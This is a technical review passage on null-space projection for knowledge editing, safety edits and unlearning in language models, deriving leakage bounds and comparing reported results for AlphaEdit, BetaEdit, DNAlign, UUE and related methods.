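*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies projection to a model's hidden states, its internal activations, while the model writes a response. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not a safety edit, but the researchers make a similar claim about preserving knowledge. A small extra network estimates how well the response will match human preferences. DNAlign uses this estimate to find a vector, called a control signal, that should make the response safer. It then removes the part of the vector that lies in a subspace built from neutral prompts and adds the rest to the hidden states.

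The researchers argue that the remaining signal cannot alter the model's representation of neutral content. But the theorem for weight changes does not carry over to this method. A projected weight change ΔWP has no effect on a preserved activation k, because Pk = 0. Adding a vector u to the activation gives

W(k + u) = Wk + Wu,

and Wu is usually not zero, even if u is perpendicular to k. Suppose k is (1, 0), u is (0, 1) and a row of W is (2, 3). The output changes from 2 to 5. DNAlign preserves the part of the hidden state that lies in the protected subspace, but it does not preserve what the next layer does with the whole state. Any protection for neutral prompts has to come from the size of the signal or from the way later layers respond to it.

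Dang and colleagues tested DNAlign on two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and an earlier version of Qwen. They used prompts from HH-RLHF, a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and a separate model scored the responses for safety and helpfulness. The average score rose from 0.141 to 1.226 for Vicuna and from 0.552 to 0.943 for Qwen. Another model rated overall quality from 1 to 10, and these ratings rose from 5.36 to 6.16 for Vicuna and from 7.15 to 7.38 for Qwen. DNAlign also did better on these measures than RE-Control, an earlier method that adjusts hidden states without this projection.

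On six sets of harmless prompts, Qwen with DNAlign sometimes had slightly lower overall quality than the original model, which the researchers attribute to strict safety filtering. They also measured variety of wording, similarity to reference answers and the preference score. These measures can help detect clumsy or repetitive writing, but a response can do well on all three and still contain a wrong calculation or a false fact. DNAlign also adds computation to every response. Processing 1,000 prompts one at a time took 124 minutes instead of 51, although the difference was about 2 minutes in batches of ten.

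## Approximate null spaces and the errors they let through

Input projection protects outputs exactly only if there is a true null space, and the layers of a language model usually don't have one. With an approximate null space, a projected update still changes the outputs it is meant to preserve, by an amount that depends on the cut-off and the size of the update. The best evidence on how much these changes matter comes from knowledge editing, where researchers have applied thousands of projected edits to the same model.

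### Exact rank and effective rank

If a layer's activations have d entries, any d linearly independent activations span the whole space, so there is no null space. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the layers that knowledge editors usually change have d = 6,400 in GPT2-XL and d = 16,384 in GPT-J, two older open models. A long magazine article has roughly 16,000 tokens. MEMIT, a widely used editing method that doesn't use projection, records activations for about 44 million tokens per layer.

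Real activations are not all independent. When Gupta and colleagues recorded only a small multiple of the minimum number of activations from Llama 2 7B, the matrix they needed to invert sometimes had no inverse, which suggests that the activations were highly correlated. But an unusual word or context can add a slight component in a new direction, which raises the exact rank. With enough varied text, the rank reaches d. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) describes this as typical of the activations used in knowledge editing. The exact null space then contains only the zero vector, so projecting an edit onto it would delete the whole edit.

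The effective rank can be far lower. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined the activation covariance at one of the Llama 3 8B layers that *AlphaEdit* changes. Each activation vector has 14,336 entries, but only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above *AlphaEdit*'s default threshold, and *AlphaEdit* treats all the others as null.

The other directions may still carry energy. If 14,300 of them had an eigenvalue of 0.01 each, they would hold 143 units of energy in total, and an edit could disturb any of it. The number of directions above a threshold equals the effective rank only if the directions below it carry almost no energy in total.

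### How much error can leak through

The leakage has a simple upper limit. Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of the covariance KKᵀ and λᵢ their eigenvalues, and let P keep only the directions whose eigenvalues are below a threshold ε. Write D for the projected update ΔWP. The change in the layer's outputs for the preserved activations is DK, and the sum of its squared entries is

‖DK‖² = trace(D KKᵀ Dᵀ) = Σ λᵢ‖Duᵢ‖².

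Each term is the energy of the preserved activations along one direction multiplied by the squared effect of the update on that direction. For the directions that P removes, Duᵢ is zero. For all the others, λᵢ is below ε, so

‖DK‖² ≤ ε Σ ‖Duᵢ‖² = ε‖D‖², and therefore ‖DK‖ ≤ √ε ‖D‖.

With a threshold of ε = 0.02 and a projected update of norm 10, the leakage is at most about 1.4. Halving this bound requires halving the norm of the update or reducing the threshold to a quarter of its value.

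An update can reach the limit exactly. In the earlier example, the recorded activation (0, 0, 0.1) gave the vertical direction an eigenvalue of 0.01. Raising the third weight in a row by 3 changes the output for that activation by 0.3, which equals the limit of √0.01 × 3. Most updates change the output by less than the limit because they spread over directions with eigenvalues well below the threshold.

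*FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) uses a different limit, which multiplies the most that the update can stretch any vector by the total size of PK. This limit is usually tighter when the update is spread over many directions, and the √ε limit is usually tighter when it is concentrated in a few. After the edit, a developer needs neither limit, because the trace formula computes the exact leakage from the weight change and the stored covariance.

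The meaning of ε depends on whether the covariance is a sum over the recorded activations or an average. Suppose there are 100,000 activations, ε is 0.02 and the update has norm 10. If the covariance is a sum, the combined error over all the activations is at most 1.4, and the root-mean-square error per activation is at most 0.0045. If it is an average, both limits are 316 times as large, at 447 for the combined error and 1.4 for the root-mean-square error.

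Papers on knowledge editing usually write this matrix as KKᵀ, which is a sum, but the matrix in MEMIT's code is probably an average. MEMIT multiplies it by 15,000 to give it enough weight against the new facts, and a sum over 44 million activations would be unlikely to need that.

An average can also be small when a few activations are large. Suppose one activation in 100,000 has a component of 44 along some direction and the rest have none. The average eigenvalue is then 44²/100,000, or about 0.019, so the direction counts as null under a threshold of 0.02. An update of norm 10 along it could change that one activation's output by 440 without changing any other recorded output. A skill that the model rarely uses could therefore produce a strong signal in the preservation set and still be unprotected.

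Both limits apply to a single layer whose inputs have not changed. If an earlier edited layer leaks, the next one receives a slightly different activation, k + e instead of k. Its output then changes by We + D(k + e), where We is the effect of the original weights on the error. If e lies in a direction that the projector treats as null, D can amplify it further. Adding up each layer's leakage on the original activations leaves out both effects.

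### AlphaEdit

Knowledge editing usually changes a matrix in the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Researchers treat this matrix as a lookup table. The key is the activation at the last token of a subject, such as a person's name, and the output is a value that encodes facts about that subject. To change a fact, the editing method uses gradient descent to find an output that would lead the model to the new answer, then calculates a weight change that produces this output.

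Fang and colleagues calculate the change in *AlphaEdit* by minimising

‖(W + ΔWP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔWP‖² + ‖ΔWPKₚ‖²,

where K₁ contains the keys for the new facts, V₁ the desired outputs and Kₚ the keys from earlier edits. Reducing the first term makes the model learn the new facts. The second term keeps the update small, and the third keeps it from disturbing earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the outputs' distance from their targets, the solution is

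ΔWP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

MEMIT's formula is similar:

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

MEMIT uses a penalty instead of a projector. It multiplies the term KKᵀ by a chosen weight to penalize changes to the outputs for preserved activations.

For the first edit of a single fact with key k, *AlphaEdit*'s formula reduces to r(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + ‖Pk‖²), where r is the desired change in the output. For example, suppose the preserved activations span the first two of three directions, k is (2, 1, 3) and one output should rise by 1. Then Pk is (0, 0, 3), and that output's row of weights changes by (0, 0, 0.3). The output for k rises by 0.9 instead of 1 because the formula also keeps the update small.

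*AlphaEdit* gives its eigenvalue threshold as 0.01 in a footnote, for activations from its 100,000 Wikipedia facts, but Liu and colleagues report it as 0.02. *EvoEdit* (2025), a related method, also uses 0.01 as an example.

In the main experiments, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives results on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts for the model to learn. An edit or a paraphrase counts as a success if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so random guessing would score about 50%. The last column gives the share of facts about similar subjects for which the model still assigns the correct answer the higher probability.

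| Model | Method | Edits learned | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | *AlphaEdit* | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| GPT-J | *AlphaEdit* | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |
| GPT2-XL | None | 22.23 | 24.34 | 78.53 |
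| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 94.70 | 85.82 | 60.50 |
| GPT2-XL | *AlphaEdit* | 99.50 | 93.95 | 66.39 |

*AlphaEdit* beat MEMIT on every measure but still lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 7.6 points for GPT-J, 12.1 for GPT2-XL and 21.6 for Llama 3. The exact theorem permits this, since the neighbouring facts need not lie in the preserved subspace, but it is a large side effect for a method meant to leave other knowledge alone. On ZsRE, a set of ordinary questions and answers, the score for unrelated questions did not fall.

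### What the projection contributes

*AlphaEdit* treats nearly every direction as null on Llama 3 8B, so its projector is almost the identity matrix and barely changes the update. Yang and colleagues ran *AlphaEdit* with and without the projector, using the same penalty on the size of the update. They measured how well the model learned the edits, applied them to paraphrases and preserved neighbouring facts. The results were nearly the same with and without the projector over most of the range of penalties they tried.

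The penalty mattered much more. Raising its weight from 0.00001 to 10, with the projector unchanged, greatly improved all three scores. This fits the leakage limit √ε‖D‖. If the projector removes only a few dozen directions, most of the protection must come from keeping ‖D‖ small.

Yang and colleagues then lowered the threshold so that the projector removed more directions. The model retained neighbouring facts better but learned far fewer of the edits. A stricter null space reduces the leakage but can remove directions that the edit needs.

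These results conflict with the original paper's account of why *AlphaEdit* works. Fang and colleagues added their projection to MEMIT and two other editors and reported average gains of 28% in editing and 43% in general ability. Both findings could be correct, because projection may help more in methods that lack *AlphaEdit*'s penalties on the size of the update and on changes to earlier edits. Yang and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, FisherEdit, which replaces the projection with a heavier penalty on changes to the weights that most affect the model's predictions. On Llama 3, FisherEdit scored 75.7 on neighbouring facts, compared with 73.3 for *AlphaEdit*, and learned slightly more edits. But their test without the projector does not depend on FisherEdit, and it is fairly strong evidence that *AlphaEdit*'s results on this model don't confirm its theorem.

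### Leakage over thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues measured the leakage directly by making 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and calculating the norm of the change in the preserved outputs. The norm would have stayed at zero if the null space were exact, but it grew as the edits accumulated and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no projector.

*AlphaEdit*, which uses projection, can leak more than MEMIT, which does not. MEMIT penalises changes along every direction in proportion to its eigenvalue, whereas *AlphaEdit* stops protecting preserved activations along directions with eigenvalues below the threshold. With a weight of 15,000, MEMIT's penalty for a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.019 is 285. *AlphaEdit*'s general penalty on the size of the update, which Liu and colleagues set to 10, is the same for every direction it leaves open to edits. If both methods use the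 same averaged covariance, MEMIT is stricter for every direction with an eigenvalue between about 0.0007 and 0.02.

Leakage also grows because the updates add up. If 2,000 updates of equal size all point the same way, their sum is 2,000 times as long as one update, and the leakage limit rises by the same factor. If they are all perpendicular, the sum is only about 45 times as long. Liu and colleagues prove that penalising changes to the keys of earlier edits keeps the sum shorter, assuming no two updates point in opposing directions. This helps explain why a penalty meant to protect earlier edits also protects general ability.

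BetaEdit keeps the projector but restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to the preserved outputs. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the preservation set and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits. The next table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits that the model learned. All three methods penalised changes to earlier edits.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | *AlphaEdit* | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
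| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |

These tests are harder than the original ones because Liu and colleagues applied one fact at a time instead of 100 and counted an edit as learned only if the new answer was the most probable one. A score of zero means the model no longer produced any of the new answers, usually because it had stopped working altogether.

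After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama 3 scored 57.4 on MMLU, close to the 60.1 a model scored after 300 edits with the usual penalty on earlier keys. Removing either the restored penalty or the refreshed projector made Llama 3 collapse by 5,000 edits, but made little difference to GPT-J after the same number of edits. The refreshed projector also kept MEMIT and two other editors working for 10,000 edits, so its benefit is not specific to AlphaEdit.

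Even with BetaEdit, Llama 3's score on neighbouring facts fell from 21.8% to 10.2% after 10,000 edits, under the stricter scoring. Its MMLU score barely fell, so a benchmark of general knowledge can miss the loss of facts close to the edited ones.

BetaEdit also depends on each edit having its own key. When Liu and colleagues attached edits to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", Llama 3 learned only 54.7% of the first 300 edits, even with the penalty on earlier keys. By 2,000 edits the model had collapsed. A safety edit usually has to change the response to many differently worded requests, so it may be closer to this case than to a list of facts about distinct people and places.

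### Merging projected edits

Errors can also enter after the projection. Sugawara and Okada studied several organisations that each edit a copy of a model with *AlphaEdit* and then merge their updates. An existing merging rule multiplies each update on the right by a matrix of weights, M, giving ΔWPM. The theorem requires PMK = 0, and PK = 0 doesn't guarantee that, because M can turn a preserved activation into one with a component in the null space.

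One experiment split 5,000 edits to GPT2-XL among ten copies of the model. Each copy's update stayed almost entirely in the approximate null space, but 14% of the merged update, measured by norm, fell outside it. Compared with making all the edits in one copy, the share of edits learned fell from 97.1% to 79.7%, and the score on neighbouring facts fell from 64.4% to 60.2%. A merging rule designed to match *AlphaEdit*'s formula removed the extra leakage. Simple averaging also keeps the merged update in the null space, since it multiplies each update by a single number. Neither rule can remove the leakage that comes from treating small eigenvalues as zero.

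### The reproduction study

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) ran the official *AlphaEdit* code on the original three models and several newer ones. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B had learned 99.3% of the CounterFact edits and scored 69.0% on neighbouring facts, close to the 98.9% and 67.9% in the original paper. The results for GPT-J and GPT2-XL also matched.

The researchers then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The scores for MMLU, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and XSTest are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed answers and false alarms. XSTest checks whether the model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

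| Edits | CounterFact edits learned | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | not reported | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The MMLU score had fallen to 0.53 by 4,000 edits and to 0.19 by 7,000. The XSTest score dropped suddenly between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, although none of the edits concerned safety. A model that always gave the same verdict would score about 0.33 on a balanced test if F1 is averaged over the two classes, so the edited model had probably stopped distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones.

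Newer models can fail much sooner. Llama 3.2 3B learned 97.5% of its first 2,000 edits, but its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000. A developer who checked only whether the edits had worked would have missed this drop. Suresh and Hariharan describe performance as stable up to 3,000 edits, which is roughly true of Llama 3 8B but not of Llama 3.2 3B.

The CounterFact results at 5,000 edits are less convincing. All four models scored between 48% and 50%, which is what guessing would give. Yet GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and its scores on general tasks had hardly changed at 5,000. Llama 3 8B's CounterFact score also partly recovered between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, even though its general ability collapsed over the same period. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-J had learned 95.9% of 5,000 edits with *AlphaEdit*, under stricter scoring.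 A fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems more likely than four models breaking at the same point and one of them recovering. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. The steady decline on Llama 3's general tasks is better evidence that the protection gradually fails as edits accumulate.

The edited models also wrote incoherent text, which the researchers could not fully explain. The edited Llama 3 scored 3.4 on how closely its writing matched a reference text, compared with 32.4 in the original paper. The unedited model scored only 3.6 in the reproduction, so editing cannot have caused most of that gap. The researchers suspected a function that handles prompts of different lengths incorrectly. Replacing it seemed to fix the unedited models' text but not the edited models'. The remaining incoherence could come from another bug, or from damage caused by editing that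 comparing the probabilities of two answers doesn't detect.

*AlphaEdit* failed on two of the newer models. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about projection, because the unedited model already performed near chance on the test. Gemma 2 2B learned only 45% of the CounterFact edits, and its score on neighbouring facts fell from 86% to 55%. Suresh and Hariharan point out that Gemma 2 normalises the output of the edited block before adding it to the rest of the model's calculation. They suggest that a guarantee about outputs before normalisation may not hold afterwards.

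If the null space is exact, the guarantee still holds, because normalising an unchanged output gives an unchanged result. But normalisation can upset the edit itself, because *AlphaEdit* calculates the change it needs as if the block's output were added directly to the residual stream. Normalisation can also enlarge leakage when the null space is only approximate. If it scales a small output up tenfold, it scales any small error in that output up by about as much. The loss of neighbouring facts in Gemma 2 is therefore consistent with the theorem, and could come from enlarged leakage, from facts outside the preserved subspace, or from unusually large updates.

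## Whether a useful safety edit fits in the directions that remain

Liu and colleagues point out that varied text usually leaves no exact null space. Researchers therefore use an approximate one. A looser threshold makes more directions available, but these must include the ones a safety edit needs.

### The smallest edit that works

Let s be a harmful request's activation at the edited layer. A projected update D satisfies D = DP, so it changes the layer's output for that request by Ds = DPs. The update acts only on Ps, the part of s outside the preserved subspace. If Ps is zero, no projected update, however large, can change the layer's output for this request. If Ps is zero at every edited layer and token position, the model's answer cannot change either.

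If Ps is small but not zero, the edit is possible but has to be large. Since ‖DPs‖ ≤ ‖D‖‖Ps‖, any update that achieves r has a norm of at least ‖r‖/‖Ps‖. The update r(Ps)ᵀ/‖Ps‖² has exactly this norm, so it is the smallest one that works. Without projection, the smallest norm is ‖r‖/‖s‖. Projection therefore multiplies the minimum size of the edit by

‖s‖/‖Ps‖ = 1/sin θ,

where θ is the angle between s and the preserved subspace.

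In the earlier three-dimensional example, the preserved subspace was the floor, and one row of weights was (1, 0, 2). Suppose a harmful request has the activation (1, 0, 0.2), which is about 11 degrees above the floor. Its output is 1.4, and the developer wants to raise it by 1. Only the third weight can change, so it has to increase by 5, from 2 to 7. Without projection, adding (0.96, 0, 0.19) to the row would be enough. That change has a length of 0.98, so the projected edit is about five times as large.

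Making the edit five times as long also makes the limit on leakage, √ε‖D‖, five times as large. The effects on inputs that nobody recorded may grow by the same factor. The extra length could be one reason why NSPO appeared to move the weights further than GRPO did.

Several requests can be impossible to edit together even if each one is easy to edit alone. Suppose a second request has the activation (0, 1, 0.2), and the developer wants to raise the output for (1, 0, 0.2) by 1 and lower the output for (0, 1, 0.2) by 1. Adding (1, −1, 0) to the row would do this, but a projected edit can't. It acts only on the component outside the floor, which is (0, 0, 0.2) for both requests, so it always changes their outputs by the same amount. A safety edit often has to treat similar requests differently, and the projector may protect the directions that separate them.

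### A proof that allows zero progress

Niu and colleagues prove that projection does not work against safety training. Their theorem states that some learning rate η > 0 gives

J(W − ηGP) ≤ J(W),

where J is the safety objective, written as a loss, and G is its gradient. They conclude that following the projected gradient "will improve safety performance", but the inequality also allows performance to stay the same. If the null space contains only the zero vector, GP is zero, the weights never move, and the theorem is still true.

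To first order, an unprojected step lowers the loss by η‖G‖², and a projected step lowers it by η‖GP‖². For a single request, the gradient G is a vector of errors times sᵀ, so the projected step lowers the loss by a fraction ‖Ps‖²/‖s‖² of what the unprojected step does. For s = (1, 0, 0.2), this fraction is 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, so the developer would need about 26 projected steps to match one ordinary step. More steps or a higher learning rate can make up for slow progress, but neither helps if the projected gradient is zero.

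Sun and colleagues show that OGPSA's projected gradient is the steepest safety descent that their constraints allow, but a step in that direction may still barely reduce the safety loss. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) states the missing condition for a related method in reinforcement learning, which is that progress is strictly positive only if the task and risk gradients do not lie along the same line. Progress scales with sin²ψ, where ψ is the angle between the two gradients, so all of it remains at 90 degrees, a quarter at 30 degrees, and about 4% at 11 degrees.

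### Identical tasks and perpendicular tasks

*TRGP*, a continual learning paper by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), describes the two extremes. In one example, a network has learned to give the answers y for the inputs x, and then has to give the same answers for the inputs −x. Reversing the sign of the weights would solve the new task, but the new inputs span the same subspace as the old ones, so projection removes the whole gradient and the network learns nothing. In the other example, the old and new inputs are perpendicular, so projection removes none of the gradient and the network learns the new task at full speed without disturbing the old one.

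Real tasks usually fall between these extremes. To find out where, TRGP computes the new task's gradient on one batch of examples and measures how much of it lies in each old task's subspace in each layer. A developer could do the same with a batch of safety examples before training to see which layers have room for the edit.

If the overlap is large, TRGP reuses the frozen weights and learns a separate scaling matrix for the new task. In the sign-reversal example, multiplying by −1 would work. But the old inputs still need the original sign, so the network has to identify which task each input belongs to. A language model would therefore first have to identify a request as harmful.

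*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) analyzes a linear layer with fixed inputs and squared-error loss. Learning a new task need not harm the old one if the weights can reach the new solution by moving only within the old task's null space. If the tasks require different outputs along a direction that both use, no single set of weights can satisfy both. In one simulation, ordinary training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Projecting the updates onto the null space kept the old loss at essentially zero but left the new task with a loss of 13.94. If a safety edit faced the same conflict, projection would preserve the old answers but leave some harmful ones in place.

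More capacity can remove the conflict. In another simulation, three shared directions produced an unavoidable loss of 4.68. Moving them one at a time into separate capacity lowered the loss to 3.16, then 1.63, then zero.

Shared directions do no harm if both tasks need the same output along them. Störk's method therefore allows changes in the subspaces of similar tasks and projects updates away from those of dissimilar ones. On handwritten digits shown at five different rotations, it reached a final accuracy of 77.1%. Full projection reached 68.4%, which was worse than the 71.4% from training with no protection. Projection had almost eliminated forgetting, so the network must have learned the new rotations much less well. But tasks that share directions lose the exact guarantee. Harmful and harmless requests about the same subject may also share many directions while needing opposite responses.

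### Stability against learning

*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* studies how the size of the null space affects both learning and forgetting. One theorem gives an upper limit on the new task's loss. If the gradients contain no noise and the learning rate is small, the limit after S steps is

L(start) − (η/2) Σ ‖GₛP‖²,

where Gₛ is the gradient at step s. The guaranteed improvement depends only on the part of each gradient that survives projection. Adding directions to the null space can only increase that part at a given step.

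The companion theorem on forgetting is less convincing. The paper argues that its upper limit rises with the dimension of the null space, because the formula contains the norm of the projector. But the usual 2-norm of any nonzero projector is 1, whatever its dimension, so the formula as printed does not show that the limit rises.

The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off. The paper's method, AdNS, restricts updates to directions shared by the null spaces from before and after the latest task. The next table compares this shared null space with an ordinary approximate one, without the method's other additions. The last two columns are calculated from the reported final accuracy and forgetting.

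| Benchmark | Forgetting, ordinary | Forgetting, shared | Accuracy just after learning, ordinary | Accuracy just after learning, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 5.0 points | 2.9 points | 80.6% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 7.7 points | 3.7 points | 82.8% | 79.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 7.7 points | 5.8 points | 66.6% | 64.8% |

The shared null space reduced forgetting on all three benchmarks, but the networks also learned each new task less well. The two effects nearly cancelled, so final accuracy rose by less than a point. As the researchers shrank the null space further, forgetting kept falling, while final accuracy rose at first and then dropped.

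### Room for a series of edits

A developer who edits a model repeatedly may want to protect each edit from later ones. If a layer's input has d entries and every edit adds r new directions to the preserved subspace, that subspace fills the whole input space after d/r edits. Störk simulated tasks that each occupied two directions, and the losses stayed at zero until the number of tasks reached half the number of dimensions.

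The attention matrices in Llama 3 8B take inputs with 4,096 entries. If the general preservation set occupies 1,000 directions and each safety edit adds 100 more, there is room for 30 edits. A feed-forward matrix with 14,336 inputs would have room for 133. Related edits would share some directions, so they would use up the space more slowly.

Edits become harder as protected directions accumulate, even before they fill the space. If m of the d directions are protected and an activation points in a random direction, the minimum edit is larger by a factor of about 1/√(1 − m/d). With 4,096 inputs, this factor is 1.15 at the start, 1.9 after 20 edits and 6.5 after 30. The true factors are probably higher, because real activations concentrate in directions that ordinary text also uses heavily.

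The number of directions a preservation set occupies depends on how strictly the developer protects it. With *AlphaEdit*'s default threshold, only a few dozen directions in one Llama 3 layer count as occupied. Störk measured a different quantity, the energy of the loss gradients, in Pythia 410M, a small language model with 1,024 dimensions. Capturing 80% of that energy took at least 285 directions at every layer. Three capabilities that each needed 285 separate directions would occupy 855, leaving too few for a fourth, and 20% of the energy for each would still be unprotected. Störk also found that protecting only a small set of leading directions did not prevent forgetting in this model.

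Suresh and Hariharan ask whether *AlphaEdit* reaches a structural limit of this kind after thousands of edits. Running out of free directions cannot explain the decline they found in Llama 3, because 5,000 facts add at most 5,000 keys at a layer, which would leave more than 9,000 of its 14,336 directions free. Accumulated leakage is a more likely cause.

*EvoEdit* provides some evidence that the remaining directions still have room at 2,000 edits. It updates the projector as edits accumulate, so that later edits also avoid the earlier ones. Between the 100th edit and the 2,000th, accuracy fell by 2% on the first 100 facts and by 7% on paraphrases of them, compared with 53% and 34% for *AlphaEdit*.

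Space can also run out when a method keeps outdated directions. In a simulation by Störk, each task used about four directions, which rotated slightly during training. A method that stored every version as a new set of directions filled all 60 dimensions and could learn nothing more. A running estimate that gradually discarded the old versions kept 93% of the space free.

### Overwriting a direction that is rarely used

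When protected directions fill the space, a developer can stop protecting the one with the smallest eigenvalue. Störk describes the resulting damage as bounded by that eigenvalue, but the damage also depends on how far the weights move. In the linear setting, moving them a distance a along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the old loss by ½λa².

The minimum size of the edit now matters again. If the harmful request has a component c along the freed direction, changing its output by r requires a movement of r/c, and the damage is

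½r²λ/c².

A small eigenvalue therefore helps only if the harmful request uses the direction more than the preserved examples do.

In the running example, recording the activation (0, 0, 0.1) gave the vertical direction an eigenvalue of only 0.01. Moving the third weight by 5 raises the output for the harmful request (1, 0, 0.2) by 1, as intended, but it also adds 0.5 to the output for the recorded activation, which should stay the same. If the request's third entry were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the weight would have to move by 10, and both outputs would rise by 1, even though the recorded activation barely uses the vertical direction.

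### Overlap between safety and other abilities

The most pessimistic evidence from language models comes from *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, in which Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to protect a model's safety from later fine-tuning, which is the reverse of protecting its abilities from a safety edit, but both goals require safety and general ability to be separable.

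Researchers found the main directions in which safety training had changed each model's weights. They then fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems or harmful responses and kept only the part of the new update along those directions. Models given this part were better at mathematics, or more harmful, than models given random parts of the update with equal energy. These directions seem to strongly affect behavior in general, not safety in particular.

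They also fine-tuned models on mathematics with 20% harmful examples mixed in. For Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics accuracy rose from 61% to 73%, and harmfulness rose from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. Removing parts of the update reduced both increases together. The researchers could not find a set of directions whose removal eliminated the harm but kept the improvement in mathematics.

Comparing the updates directly gave similar results. In models trained only for safety, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. The researchers also recorded activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful content. Activations from the two harmful datasets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those from the mathematics dataset.

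These results make a clean separation unlikely, but they do not rule out a projected edit. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dominant directions, but an edit can use any nonzero component, however weak. They measure overlap as an average squared cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. The request (1, 0, 0.2) has an overlap of 0.96 with the floor, yet the developer can still edit it with an edit five times the usual size.

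Their projector, like CoSO's printed formula, restricts a layer's outputs rather than the inputs that an update acts on. The activation experiment is therefore more relevant, although it used only the last generated token of each response.

### How far unlearning can go

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the limit directly. Its method, UUE, adds a square matrix after the feed-forward block in several layers. The matrix starts as the identity, so at first it changes nothing. UUE then applies a projected update that pushes the activations for unwanted texts away from those that would produce the original answers.

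The limit on editing a single request also applies here. If the activations for the unwanted texts lie wholly inside the preserved subspace, no projected update can change them.

UUE was tested on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity on which guessing would score 25%. The hazardous score below is the average for the two subjects, and the general score is accuracy on MMLU questions about related topics.

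| Model | Hazardous, before | Hazardous, after | General, before | General, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1.5B | 43.3% | 34.4% | 43.9% | 41.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 54.5% | 35.4% | 60.8% | 48.7% |
| Yi 34B | 62.5% | 36.3% | 72.6% | 71.0% |

UUE removed much of the hazardous knowledge but left all three models about 10 points above guessing. Zephyr also lost 12 points on the general questions, so fitting the edit into an approximate null space did not protect that ability. Yi lost much less, but it still scored 45.2% on hazardous biology. A larger model may have more room for the edit, but three different models are too few to establish that.

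Another experiment shows that limiting the available directions did not constrain the edit much. The researchers trained Phi to forget invented authors and varied the eigenvalue threshold. Before unlearning, the similarity between the model's answers and the ones to be forgotten was 0.953. After unlearning, it was 0.318 with a threshold of 0.01 and only slightly higher, 0.332, with a threshold of 0.001. Raising the threshold to 0.1 hardly improved forgetting but reduced performance on the knowledge to be kept. The choice of layers mattered much more, since editing late layers left the similarity at 0.655 and editing early layers badly damaged the knowledge to be kept.

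Disrupting an answer may also need less precise control than teaching a good replacement. Some of UUE's answers about the invented authors were incomplete or incoherent, which counts as forgetting but would be a poor way to refuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not establish how good the responses are.

### Angles between tasks

Some tasks seem to be far enough apart that projection would keep most of an edit's progress. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, fine-tuned models with LoRA on sequences of image and language tasks. The angles between the tasks' gradient subspaces ranged from 45 to 71 degrees. If a safety gradient were 60 degrees from the protected subspace, projection would keep 75% of the first-order progress, and the smallest edit that made the same progress as before would be about 15% larger.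 But these were separate classification tasks, which probably have less in common than harmful and harmless requests about the same subject.

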